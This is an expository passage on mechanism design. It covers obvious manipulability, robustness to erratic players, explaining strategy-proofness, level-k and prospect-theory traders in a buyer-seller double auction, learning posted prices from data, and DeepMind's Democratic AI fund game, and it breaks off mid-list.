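A designer who can't use a mechanism that passes these tests may still be able to avoid rewarding the most tempting lies. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a way to identify them. A lie that sometimes helps the person telling it is an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty. People can spot such lies without comparing lying with honesty case by case. A mechanism that rewards some lies is still *not obviously manipulable* if none of them is an obvious manipulation.

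Some school systems have used a procedure in which acceptances are final at each step. An honest applicant who ranks a popular school first may lose a place at a safe school that only those who ranked it first could get. Ranking the safe school first is an obvious manipulation because its worst possible result is better than that of ranking honestly. In the version of deferred acceptance where the schools apply to the students, a student can sometimes gain by lying, but no lie has a better best or worst possible result than honesty.

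The double auction fails even this weaker test. Suppose a buyer values the item at 420 dollars. If she bids honestly, her best case is that the seller asks for 0 dollars, the price is the midpoint of 210, and she gains 210. If she bids 300 instead, the midpoint in that case is 150 and she gains 270. The worst case is no gain with either bid, so the lower bid is an obvious manipulation.

It is less clear that passing the test makes people more honest. One piece of evidence comes from efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which can ignore an applicant's priority at a school if that priority harms others without helping the applicant. Applicants can gain from some lies under this method, but not from any obvious ones. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* cites an earlier experiment in which people were honest more often under this method than under ordinary deferred acceptance, although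 only the latter is strategy-proof.

The other safeguard limits the damage that erratic people can do. In 2002 Kfir Eliaz considered a planner who knows that at most $k$ participants may behave unpredictably, but not which ones. Everyone else's strategy has to stay best whoever the erratic people are and whatever they do. Eliaz showed that with $n$ participants who know each other's preferences, a planner can achieve a broad class of goals under this requirement as long as $k$ is less than $n/2-1$. With five participants, the limit is one erratic person.

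A dominant strategy is a person's best choice whatever others do, so it already meets the incentive part of this requirement. But the outcome may still need protection from mistakes. Suppose five people propose budgets of 100, 120, 130, 150 and 160 dollars for a shared fund. The average is 132 and the median is 130. If the last person types 10,000 by mistake, the average jumps to 2,100 while the median stays at 130. The median is also strategy-proof when each person wants the budget to be as close as possible to the amount they prefer.

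Joseph Halpern and several co-authors extended the idea to people who deviate on purpose. They call an equilibrium $(k,t)$-*robust* if it tolerates deviations by up to $k$ rational players acting together and up to $t$ players whose goals are unknown. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2019) ask when $n$ players could replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves and keep this protection. It is enough that $n>3k+3t$ if messages arrive on a fixed schedule, or $n>4k+4t$ if they can take any amount of time. A group of ten could cope with three deviators in the first case and two in the second. Neither result helps in a trade between two people, because both require more than three people to tolerate even one deviator.

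### Explaining the rules

Sometimes a mediator can keep a complicated mechanism and explain it better. People usually explain deferred acceptance by going through the algorithm, which doesn't make it clear why participants should be honest. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) propose a *menu description* instead. Each participant learns that the others' reports determine a menu of results, and that they will receive the result on it that they ranked highest. Since their own report can't change the menu, lying can't get them a better result.

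*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), an earlier version of this work, explains how to find an applicant's menu under deferred acceptance. The mediator leaves the applicant out and runs the version in which schools do the applying. The menu is every school that would prefer this applicant to someone it was matched with, or to an empty place. The result is the same as under the usual algorithm, but the proof requires substantial mathematics, so participants have to take it on trust.

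Gonczarowski and Heffetz (2024) compared such descriptions in an experiment with 542 people. Many participants learned to calculate the algorithm's results correctly without realising that honesty was safe. People who read a menu description scored 71% on questions about that safety, against 54% for a comparison group. The effect on behaviour was small, and between 48% and 59% of rankings were honest, depending on the group. But people whose understanding passed a certain threshold ranked honestly at very high rates.

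Katuscak and Kittsteiner (2025) had more success with a similar description in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*. They used a different matching method, top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Their description increased honesty, especially among people who were good with numbers, who probably needed the help least.

A mediator could also advise people to be honest. The effect of such advice is hard to measure because people may follow it to please the experimenter. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2021) therefore gave the same advice in a second-price auction, where it is good, and in a pay-your-bid auction, where it is bad. It had a much larger effect in the second-price auction, particularly on people who understood the rules well.

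People have some reason to be wary when they are told that honesty is their best strategy. The American medical match once told students this when it wasn't true of the algorithm then in use. Google made the same mistake about its advertising auctions. In Israel, the organisers of a match for psychology degrees gave applicants a lecture proving that honesty was safe, but some remained unconvinced.

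Honest reporting is also an unreliable sign that people understand the rules, because many tell the truth out of habit. To separate habit from understanding, Guillen and Veszteg (2019) reversed the rules so that the dominant strategy was to submit one's ranking upside down. They concluded that roughly half of the honesty under the ordinary rules came from people following a default. This hardly matters for a mediator that needs only honest reports, as long as people keep following the default, but a rumour or bad advice could easily change what they do.

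Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can explain rules better. In *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) registered an experiment with 200 people that uses both ordinary and reversed deferred acceptance. Half the participants can ask a chatbot about the instructions, but it may not recommend a ranking or reveal that the mechanism is strategy-proof. If the chatbot only encouraged honesty, it would help participants under the ordinary rules and harm them under the reversed ones. The registration includes no results.

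A larger trial studies real applications to Chinese universities, where students often aim too low because they fear that an ambitious first choice will hurt their chances at a later one. Chen, Jiang and Liu (2026) planned to explain the rules to 900 students. A third would also practise in a simulation, and another third would practise with advice from a language model. In a pilot with 109 students, practice without AI raised the ambition of first choices by nearly half a standard deviation and the quality of the colleges that admitted them by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These estimates are imprecise because the pilot was small, and the registration gives no results for the AI advice.

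Participants may also send AI agents to report for them. *Engineering Simplicity* tested agents built on four families of language models and found that, like people, the agents bid closer to what the item was worth to them in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

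## Designing for the mistakes people are predicted to make

A mediator can predict the mistakes people will make and choose the rules that work best given those mistakes, instead of choosing rules that need no skill. For the buyer and the seller, that could mean returning to the double auction, which creates an average of 84 dollars per pair in equilibrium, compared with 75 for the posted price. If the traders depart from equilibrium, the result depends on how they do so. Designers can train neural models on people's past choices to predict this, but economists have simpler models that come from theory.

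### Reasoning a fixed number of steps

In the level-k model, people choose the best reply to what they expect, but they expect others to be less sophisticated than themselves. The model starts from an *anchor* $s^0$, which describes how people would play on gut feeling alone. A level 1 player best responds to the anchor, a level 2 player best responds to level 1, and so on:

$$s_i^k(\theta_i)\ \text{maximizes}\ E\big[u_i(g(m_i,s_{-i}^{k-1}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\ \text{over}\ m_i.$$

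In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the strategies that people expect are the ones the others actually use. Here they are always one step behind.

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, work through an example of Crawford's that is the same as the running trade. The anchor is a random number between 0 and 1. A level 1 buyer therefore expects asks to start from 0, and by the earlier formula bids $2v/3$. A level 1 seller expects bids to go up to 1 and asks $2c/3+1/3$. They trade only when $v-c\ge 1/2$, and the average gain is

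$$\int_{1/2}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,dd=\frac1{12},$$

or 50 dollars. The posted price does much better.

Level 2 traders expect to face level 1 traders, who drive a hard bargain. The buyer expects asks to start from 1/3 and bids $2v/3+1/9$, and the seller expects bids to stop at 2/3 and asks $2c/3+2/9$. Traders who expect no deal name their own value. Two level 2 traders make a deal whenever the gap is more than about 1/6, and create 92 dollars on average. This exceeds Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 84 dollars, which applies only in equilibrium. Each trader expects a tougher opponent than they face, so both concede too much and make some deals that would have been lost in equilibrium.

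People who bid what the item is worth to them do better still as a pair. They trade whenever $v>c$ and create the full average gain of 1/6, or 100 dollars. But each of them is making a mistake, because each could gain more by bidding differently. Against a sincere seller, a buyer with a value of 420 dollars gains 73.50 dollars on average by bidding 420, and could gain 98 by bidding 280.

| Traders | They trade when | Average gain in dollars | Division |
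|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | $v-c\ge 1/2$ | 50 | 25 each |
| One level 1, one level 2 | $v-c\ge 1/3$ | 74 | 44 to level 1, 30 to level 2 |
| Both in equilibrium | $v-c\ge 1/4$ | 84 | 42 each |
| Sincere buyer, level 1 seller | $v\ge (2c+1)/3$ | 89 | 22 to the buyer, 67 to the seller |
| Both level 2 | $v-c\ge 1/6$, roughly | 92 | 46 each |
| Both sincere | $v>c$ | 100 | 50 each |

Mistakes can therefore raise or lower the total, and the person who makes them doesn't always lose by them. When a level 1 trader meets a level 2 trader, the level 2 trader has the right expectations and still gets less. Underbidding out of ignorance works like a commitment to bargain hard, so a well-informed opponent has to give way. A sincere trader, by contrast, gives up most of the gain to any opponent who takes advantage of that sincerity.

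The mediator therefore has to know which mistakes traders make to choose between the double auction and the posted price. If all traders are either level 1 or level 2, in the same proportions on both sides, the double auction does better only when fewer than about 44% of them are level 1. The posted price creates 75 dollars whether traders are level 1 or level 2.

### Noisy choices and distorted odds

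A level 1 trader makes the same mistake every time. In models of *quantal response*, people instead choose with some noise, and better options are likelier but never certain. If $U(m)$ is what a person expects to gain from message $m$, the usual formula for the probability of choosing it is

$$\Pr(m)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\lambda U(m')}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the best reply. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people also correctly predict the noise in each other's choices.

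Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 per dollar and the mediator posts a price of 300 dollars. The other side accepts half the time, so a buyer with a value of 420 dollars expects to gain 60 dollars by accepting, and accepts with probability 95%. A buyer with a value of 312 dollars expects to gain only 6 dollars, and accepts with probability 57%. If both sides choose this way, the average gain from the posted price falls from 75 dollars to about 71. As in the laboratory test of the peace mediator, most of the errors cost the people who make them little, and the remedy is again to avoid near-ties.

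Other departures concern how people value risks. In *cumulative prospect theory*, developed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort the probabilities. Take a gamble whose possible gains have subjective values $y_1\ge y_2\ge\dots\ge y_t\ge 0$ and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_t$. Its value to the person is

$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big[w(p_1+\dots+p_j)-w(p_1+\dots+p_{j-1})\big]\,y_j,$$

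where the weighting function $w$ rises from 0 to 1. For losses there is a separate weighting function, and the sum starts from the worst outcome. If $w(p)=p$, the formula for gains reduces to the ordinary expected value.

*Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) uses the function $w(p)=e^{-\sqrt{-\ln p}}$ in some of its examples. A person with these weights treats a 90% chance as if it were 72%, but a 40% chance as if it were 38%. That is enough to make lying more attractive than honesty in Myerson's repaired trade, where honesty is better by only a dollar on average. An honest eager seller there has a 50% chance of 50 dollars and a 40% chance of 20, while one who lies has a 40% chance of 80. With the distorted weights, and money taken at face value, honesty is worth 27.50 and lying 30.70, so this seller lies despite knowing the odds and expecting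 the buyer to be honest.

The posted price also works under this distortion. Accepting a good price brings a chance of a gain and no chance of a loss, and a person with any increasing weighting function prefers that to nothing.

### When asking for the truth changes the outcome

In the proof of the revelation principle, the mediator plays people's old strategies for them. This doesn't work for people who weren't in equilibrium to begin with.

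Suppose a mediator knows that both traders are level 1. It asks for their values, computes the bid $2v/3$ and the ask $2c/3+1/3$, and applies the midpoint rule. A buyer who honestly reports a value of 300 dollars never trades. By claiming 450, the buyer would trade with every seller whose cost is below 150, and would gain an average of 6.25 dollars. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires each original strategy to be the best reply to what the others actually did. This buyer's original bid of 200 was the best reply to random asks, but it is useless against the real ones.

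The switch can also help. Suppose the mediator asks for values but applies the *equilibrium* formulas, so that the item changes hands whenever the reported gap is at least 1/4. For traders in equilibrium, this is equivalent to the double auction. A level 1 trader expects the other side's report to be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, just as honest reports would be, so honesty is the best reply. Level 2 traders expect honest reports from level 1 traders and are honest too, and the same holds at every higher level. The mediator in effect bargains for the traders, and the average gain is 84 dollars at all levels. The ordinary double auction creates only 50 if both traders are level 1, because they bargain badly on their own.

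The trick works here because the anchor happens to match the true distribution of values. According to de Clippel and colleagues, Crawford showed that a mediator can often adapt the standard methods if it knows each trader's level. Without that knowledge, it generally needs a posted price, possibly a random one, to get honest reports at every level. Crawford also found that requiring honest reports can be needlessly restrictive, as the level 2 traders' 92 dollars suggest.

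When people follow prospect theory, the revelation principle can fail even in equilibrium. Phade and Anantharam give an example with two gambles, one paying about 4.60 or nothing and the other about 3.30 or 1. The two outcomes of each gamble are equally likely. Under the weighting function above, both gambles are worth exactly 2 to the player, who would choose either over a sure 1.99. But if the mediator says it will toss a coin later to decide which gamble to run, the combination is worth only 1.985, and the player takes the sure 1.99.

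Suppose the goal is for players of this type to end up with each gamble half the time. The mediator can let the players pick a gamble themselves, and those who toss their own coin first will produce the right mix. In a direct mechanism, where players report only their type, the mediator has to toss the coin afterwards. That gives players a reason to lie, because they care about when the uncertainty is resolved, even though they don't mind revealing their type.

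Phade and Anantharam's remedy is a *mediated mechanism*, which works in this order:

1. The mediator draws a private message for each participant from a distribution that everyone knows.
2. Each participant reads their own message and reports a type.
3. The mediator chooses the outcome, possibly at random, based on the messages and the reports.

They prove that if any such mechanism achieves a goal in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, another one achieves it with everyone reporting truthfully, whatever message they receive. In the example, the mediator tosses the coin first and tells the player the result. With several participants, the messages may need to be private, because announcing them all publicly doesn't always restore the principle for Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

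Their work also shows a limit of strategy-proofness. In another of their examples, honesty is a player's best choice against each of the two reports the opponent could make. Yet if the player thinks the two reports are equally likely, lying is better, because uncertainty about the opponent has the same effect as the mediator's late coin toss. They call a strategy *belief-dominant* if it is best under every belief about the others' reports. For people who maximize expected value, this is the same as an ordinary dominant strategy, but for people who distort probabilities it is a stronger requirement. A mediator whose rules involve lotteries should therefore check that honesty is belief-dominant.

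### Rules that work at every level

De Clippel and colleagues show that people who aren't in equilibrium are mostly no easier to steer towards a good outcome than people who are, if the mediator wants the same outcome whatever people's levels are. They assume that participants may be at any level from 1 up to some limit of at least 2, and that the mediator doesn't know who is at which level.

A level 2 participant expects opponents to be level 1, and is correct when they are. If the rules work for this combination of levels, each type's message leads to the outcome intended for that type. The participant chose their own message as a best reply, so they must like their own outcome at least as much as the one they would get by sending another type's message. This is the ordinary condition for honesty to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

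Honesty also has to be strictly better for the participant than any lie that would ever change the outcome, because a participant who is indifferent between the two might tell the lie.

The addition rules out little more than ties. It allows Myerson and Satterthwaite's optimal trading rule and Myerson's repaired trade, which has a margin of a dollar. It rules out the peace mediator in the laboratory because that mediator left weak players indifferent. But the full limit of 84 dollars for the running trade applies again whenever the mediator can't rule out that some traders are level 1 and others level 2, even if it could choose the anchor.

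De Clippel and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any goal that meets the condition can be reached at every level by asking people for their types, as long as the anchor is honesty. They cite experiments in which people seemed to treat honesty as the natural starting point.

For random anchors that don't match the true distribution, they propose a stranger device. Each of two traders reports a value and a number between $-1$ and 1. The mediator uses a trader's reported value only if that trader's number is a whole-number multiple of the other's. Otherwise, it replaces the value with a random draw from the true distribution. A level 1 trader thinks the other's number is random, so they expect the other's value to be replaced almost certainly, which gives them the same odds as facing an honest opponent. They can guarantee that their own value is used only by sending 0, which is a multiple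 of every number. So a level 1 trader sends an honest value and a 0, as does everyone at higher levels.

In theory this works for every anchor that spreads the numbers smoothly. In practice 0 may seem so obvious that people expect others to pick it by instinct, which would disrupt the calculation. De Clippel and colleagues raise this problem and want experiments to test such rules. The device also requires the mediator and the traders to know the true odds of each type, because it allows only their expectations about behaviour to be wrong.

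A mediator can do better than the limit only by accepting different outcomes for people at different levels, as the double auction does. In an extreme case, an auction that Crawford and co-authors designed in 2009 earns as much as the seller likes if both bidders' levels are odd, and nothing otherwise. De Clippel and colleagues object that a person's level doesn't determine what they want, so there is no moral reason to treat people differently because of it. They add that such rules can backfire if the mediator is wrong about the mix of levels.

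### Finding out a person's level

A mediator is unlikely to learn people's levels by having them play a short test game before the real negotiation. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between the two sets of levels. If Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family, that didn't predict which of them would do so in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict levels either.

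So a level seems to describe how someone approaches a particular game rather than a lasting trait. The model may still describe behaviour well after the fact, especially among beginners. A mediator that sets one rule for a large market needs to know only the share of people at each level, and those shares could hold steady while individuals move between levels. But the 44% threshold for the double auction would be useful only to a mediator that had measured the shares in that auction, with similar traders. De Clippel and colleagues cite a further complication, which is that people reason to different depths depending on how sophisticated they expect their opponents to be.

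### Leaving people confused

Some designs rely on people being confused, but not on predicting what they will do as a result. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, call a mechanism simple if everyone can identify their best strategy at the level of sophistication the designer assumes. In a complex mechanism, at least one type of participant can't decide between several strategies. The designer assumes only that people avoid strategies they can recognise as bad. A complex mechanism *strongly dominates* a simple one if it gives the designer a higher average payoff however the confused participants choose.

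In the leading example, a platform serves two traders who can each buy or sell one unit of an asset. The asset is worth 0 or 2/3 to the first trader and 1/3 or 1 to the second. Both values are low 40% of the time, and both are high another 40%. The platform charges the buyer a fee of 1/3.

In the best simple mechanism, the platform asks the first trader to sell at a price of 0. If that trader refuses, the platform asks the second to sell at 1/3. Each can see the right answer without thinking about the other. But if both values are high, both refuse and nothing happens, so the platform earns only 1/5 on average.

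Now suppose the platform adds a third step in which, if both traders have refused, it asks the first to sell at 2/3. A trade then always takes place, and the platform always earns 1/3. But a first trader who values the item at 0 no longer knows what to do at the start. Selling at once gains them nothing. If they refuse, they gain 2/3 if the second trader also refuses to sell, but if the second trader agrees, they have to pay 2/3, including the fee, for something worthless to them. Someone who can't reason through the second trader's choices may either sell or refuse.

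A designer can also use confusion to pursue a fairer goal than profit. Suppose two voters choose between A, B and C, and the designer cares most about the less satisfied voter. The best obviously strategy-proof rule lets one voter decide alone. Under an alternative rule, the first voter can insist on A, insist on B, or let the second voter choose between A and C. Only a first voter who ranks C first, B second and A last is confused, because the only way to get C risks getting A. Li and Dworczak show that the designer does better on average under this alternative rule, whichever option that voter takes.

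These results assume that the designer knows how likely each type is, cares only about its own objective, and can count on people to take part. They don't justify using the double auction for the running trade. No other strategy dominates bidding 0 for the buyer or asking 600 dollars for the seller. If they make those choices, they don't trade, so the double auction can't guarantee more than the posted price. Li and Dworczak also identify cases that favor simple rules. In the standard trade between a buyer and a seller, no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best strategy-proof one for a profit-seeking designer, under a regularity condition. When a seller faces a single buyer, and no option the buyer might plausibly choose leaves the buyer worse off than staying out, the seller usually can't improve on a posted price without risking a loss in some other case.

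Designers can more often find complex rules that are never worse for them and sometimes better. For example, an ascending auction might let bidders jump to a higher price. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 dollars jumps from 10 to 30 when the only rival would have quit at 20. The bidder still gains 10, but would have gained 20 by waiting. Li and Dworczak also describe a much cruder option, a bet on a coin that almost always lands on tails. The bet pays a large sum on heads and costs the same sum on tails. Someone who looks at each result separately, without weighing the odds, can't rule out accepting. They admit that few people are likely to take this bet, but note that sellers often offer options that look unattractive, in the hope that some customers won't notice. No experiment had yet tested whether such additions benefit the designer, and Li and Dworczak suggest trying the auction with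 jump bids.

### What counts as a participant's interest

A mediator that designs around people's mistakes can't simply infer what they want from what they choose. A level 1 buyer's low bid reflects what the buyer expects, and is weak evidence of what the item is worth to them. A natural alternative is to consider what people would choose if they understood the rules and knew the odds. The answer is fairly clear for level-k players and noisy choosers, because both models assume ordinary preferences and attribute mistakes to either wrong beliefs about other players or random error.

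Prospect theory is a harder case. The eager seller with distorted weights prefers a 40% chance of 80 dollars to the honest option, and loses a dollar on average by choosing it. Phade and Anantharam treat the weights as part of the seller's preferences, and their mediator tries to accommodate them. Someone else might regard the weights as an error, like an arithmetic mistake, and want the mediator to protect the seller's money. One way to decide is to explain the odds and the averages, then see whether the seller still wants the gamble. A seller who does is no more obviously mistaken than the seller who would give up 10 dollars to avoid a humiliating price. But this test depends on the explanation, because people's answers can change with the wording of the question, and a persuasive AI system might get them to endorse almost anything.

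Whether a mediator may benefit from people's mistakes is a separate question. The best case for allowing it starts from the fact that every rule handles mistakes in some way, and simple rules have drawbacks too. Two level 2 traders create 92 dollars in the double auction and 75 at the posted price. Both would do better to choose the auction if they could choose the rule before learning their values, and it would be odd to deny them the extra 17 dollars because they earn it by misjudging each other. The platform's third question can be defended in a similar way. It was added to reach the 40% of cases in which both traders have high values and would otherwise miss a worthwhile trade, not to trap anyone, and nobody loses anything if the confused trader sells at once.

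The case against designing for predicted mistakes is that the losses can fall on the people being mediated. Given the odds in the example, a first trader with a value of 0 who holds out loses 0.4 on average, while the platform earns its fee regardless and so has no reason to explain the danger. With the biased coin, the platform profits from the mistake itself, so it has a reason to encourage more of them. Even a mediator that takes no profit can leave sincere people worse off. In the double auction, a sincere buyer who meets a level 1 seller gets 22 dollars, compared with 37.50 at the posted price, although the pair gains more in total. Li argues that simple rules prevent this kind of unfairness, where one side does better only because it is more sophisticated. Simple rules also spare people mental effort and let them take part without trusting the designer. Trust matters especially to a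 mediator because people tell it things in confidence that they would never tell the other side.

The two cases conflict less if the mediator has to be open about its rules. A mediator that asks people for their values and works out the equilibrium bids for them can explain exactly what it is doing, and the explanation gives them another reason to be honest. Customers would abandon the biased coin as soon as they understood it. The extra gains from level 2 traders would also shrink, because traders who learned how the other side actually bids would stop conceding so much. A mediator acting on the participants' behalf therefore has good reason to rely only on mistakes it would be willing to point out to them.

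Openness doesn't protect people who remain confused after hearing the explanation. To protect them, the mediator could require that every option they might plausibly choose leaves them better off than staying out. Li and Dworczak show that under this requirement the platform can no longer be sure of earning more than it would with the simple mechanism.

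## Learning rules from observed behaviour

A mediator can also learn how people behave from data, instead of taking a model of their mistakes from theory. What it needs to learn depends on its rules. At a posted price, people do best by answering honestly, so the mediator only has to learn what they want. In a double auction, it also has to learn how they act on what they want, and the same data can fit several combinations of wants and behaviour.

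Suppose a buyer in the double auction bids 330 dollars. If the buyer is playing the equilibrium, the item is worth 420 dollars to them. If they are a level 1 player, it is worth 495, and if they are sincere, it is worth 330. A model that imitates past bids can predict the next bid without identifying which kind of buyer this is. But a mediator considering a switch to a posted price of 400 dollars needs to know, because the sincere buyer would refuse and the other two would accept.

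*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses neural networks to find rules, and describes two ways to model participants. An imitation model copies what people did, while an incentive-based model infers what they seem to want and assumes they pursue it. Both can predict badly in conditions unlike those in their data.

### How many observations a price needs

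In the running trade, a posted price creates an average gain of $p(1-p)/2$, which is highest at 300 dollars. A price of $x$ dollars lowers the average gain by $(x-300)^2/1200$ dollars per pair. An error of 60 dollars lowers it by only 3 dollars, so a rough estimate of the best price is enough.

When buyers' and sellers' values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the mean of that distribution, as Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021) explain in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*. A mediator that has seen $n$ past values can post their average. With uniform values the average gain is then

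$$\frac18-\frac1{24n},$$

which is $25/n$ dollars short of the best price. One past value is enough for 50 dollars per pair, ten for 72.50, and twenty-five for 74.

The 50 dollars from a single past value is exactly half of the ideal 100, and the fraction is the same for every continuous distribution that buyers and sellers share. The seller's cost, the past value and the buyer's value are three independent draws from that distribution, so their six possible orders are equally likely. A price equal to the past value leads to a trade only when it falls between a lower cost and a higher buyer's value, and the trade then creates a gain equal to the whole gap between the lowest and highest draws. The ideal rule allows a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the cost, even if the past value is below both or above both. If it is below both, the gain is the gap between the two higher draws, and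 if it is above both, the gain is the gap between the two lower draws. These two gains add up to one more whole gap, so the ideal rule creates twice as much on average.

If buyers and sellers come from different distributions, no fixed price can guarantee any particular fraction of the possible gains, even when the mediator knows both distributions. Researchers therefore often measure *welfare* instead, which is the item's value to whoever ends up with it. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2020) proves that a mediator with no prior information can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best welfare either, because it doesn't know whether the item is worth cents or millions. But if the mediator knows one past seller's cost and uses it as the price, it can guarantee half of the best welfare.

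The reason is that the past seller and the present one are equally likely to have the lower cost. If the buyer values the item more than both of them do, half the time the present seller has the lower cost and accepts, and the item goes to the buyer. If the buyer's value lies between the two costs, half the time the present seller has the higher cost and rightly keeps the item. The item is then worth more to the seller than anything lost in the other half of cases. If the buyer's value is below both costs, no trade happens, which is the right outcome.

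Half of the best welfare can be a very weak guarantee, though. In the running trade, the item is worth 300 dollars to the average seller and the ideal rule raises average welfare to 400 dollars, so a mediator that forbade all trade would achieve 75% of the best welfare. The guarantee is more useful in markets where buyers usually value the item far more than sellers do. According to *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026), Kang and Vondrák found distributions for which no fixed price achieves more than 73.85% of the best welfare, even if the mediator knows the distributions completely.

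A mediator that uses its data to make a profit does worse for the traders. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) analyses one that takes two past values, charges the buyer the higher one, pays the seller the lower one, and keeps the difference. In the running trade, this creates gains of 30 dollars per pair, including the mediator's profit. If buyers' and sellers' values come from the same distribution, but that distribution could be anything, the mediator can't guarantee more than 7/24 (about 29%) of the ideal gains.

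### Learning from yes and no

A mediator that posts prices normally sees only whether each side accepted, not how much each side values the deal. It would learn faster if it fixed the price and then asked both sides for their exact values, but honesty would then no longer be an *obviously* dominant strategy.

Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, calculate how much slower the mediator learns from yes and no. In their model, $T$ pairs arrive one after another, and the mediator posts a price $p_t$ to each. If $G_t(p)$ is the gain that price $p$ would create for pair $t$, the regret is

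$$\max_p\ E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t(p)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t(p_t)\Big],$$

the total shortfall from the best fixed price. If the mediator learns both values after each round, it can keep the regret to the order of $T^{1/2}$ whatever the distribution. If it sees only the two answers, the order is $T^{2/3}$, provided that the traders' values are independent and not too concentrated at any point. In these worst cases, halving the average shortfall per pair takes four times as many pairs when the mediator sees values and eight times as many when it sees only answers.

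Yes-or-no answers are less informative because a completed trade doesn't reveal how much the traders gained. The method that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose gets around this by splitting the gain in two. With independent values, the average gain at price $p$ is

$$\Pr(c\le p)\,E[\max(v-p,0)]+\Pr(v\ge p)\,E[\max(p-c,0)].$$

The mediator can find the two probabilities by posting $p$ and counting how often each side accepts, and the two averages by posting random prices. At a price of 300 dollars, for example, a buyer with a value of 420 would gain 120 dollars. That buyer would accept 40% of random prices between 300 and 600, and 40% of that 300-dollar range is 120. Buyers overall accept a quarter of the random prices in this range, so their average gain is a quarter of 300 dollars, or 75 dollars. Half of sellers accept 300, so the buyers' part of the formula is half of 75, or 37.50 dollars.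 The sellers' part is the same, so the total is 75 dollars, which matches the earlier result.

Random prices cost money while the mediator is learning. In the running trade, a random price between 0 and 600 creates 50 dollars on average, 25 less than the best price. A mediator that expects 1,000 pairs and tries random prices on $1000^{2/3}=100$ of them gives up 2,500 dollars, or 2.50 dollars per pair. With a million pairs, it needs 10,000 trials, and the cost falls to 25 cents per pair.

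If the two traders' values are linked, yes-or-no answers may never be enough. Suppose a market contains three equally common kinds of pair, and the mediator knows that it is one of these two:

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of pair | cost 0, value 180 | cost 0, value 180 |
| Second kind | cost 0, value 360 | cost 0, value 600 |
| Third kind | cost 300, value 600 | cost 300, value 360 |
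| Average gain at a price of 120 | 180 | 260 |
| Average gain at a price of 330 | 220 | 220 |

The best price is 330 in market A and 120 in market B. But at any single price, the two markets produce the same answers equally often, so the mediator could watch a million trades without learning which market it is in. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to $T$, so the average shortfall never shrinks to zero.

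The mediator can avoid this problem by quoting different prices to the two sides. If it offers the seller 100 dollars and asks the buyer for 450, both traders sometimes accept in market B, but they never both accept in market A. When both accept, the mediator has to keep the 350-dollar difference or give it to someone other than the traders. As with Schwartz and Wen's mechanism, dropping the requirement that payments balance exactly gives the mediator more options.

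More recent work counts how many answers the mediator needs to learn the distribution itself. If the mediator observes values in full, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations to estimate every probability to within $\varepsilon$, a classical result that *Optimal Regret for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reviews. Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Uniform Approximation for Multi-Dimensional CDFs and Fixed-Price Mechanisms*, show that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ are enough when each observation is a single yes or no. For an error of five percentage points, that is roughly 400 observations in the first case and 8,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

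These numbers are manageable for a marketplace that handles thousands of similar trades, but out of reach for a mediator of boundary disputes or company break-ups, which may see a handful of comparable cases a year. The results also depend on the population staying the same. If values can change in any way over time, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average shortfall will shrink, even if every value becomes public after the trade.

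### Democratic AI

When honesty isn't a dominant strategy, the mediator has to learn how people respond to its rules. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt, a project at the AI company DeepMind that used a game about a shared fund.

Four people play for ten rounds. In every round, the *head* player receives 10 coins, and the three *tail* players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four players.

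Suppose the tail players receive 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head player contributes 5 of 10. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Koster and colleagues took three rules from political philosophy, which would divide it like this:

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.00 | 6.40 |
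| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.89 | 7.77 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, each contributed coin returns only 0.40 coins to the player who gave it, so each player earns more by contributing nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule removes this incentive, and head players gave more as the game went on. However, it preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to give more, while head players' contributions stayed flat.

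The search for a better rule went through these steps:

1. *Collect.* The researchers gathered about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules.
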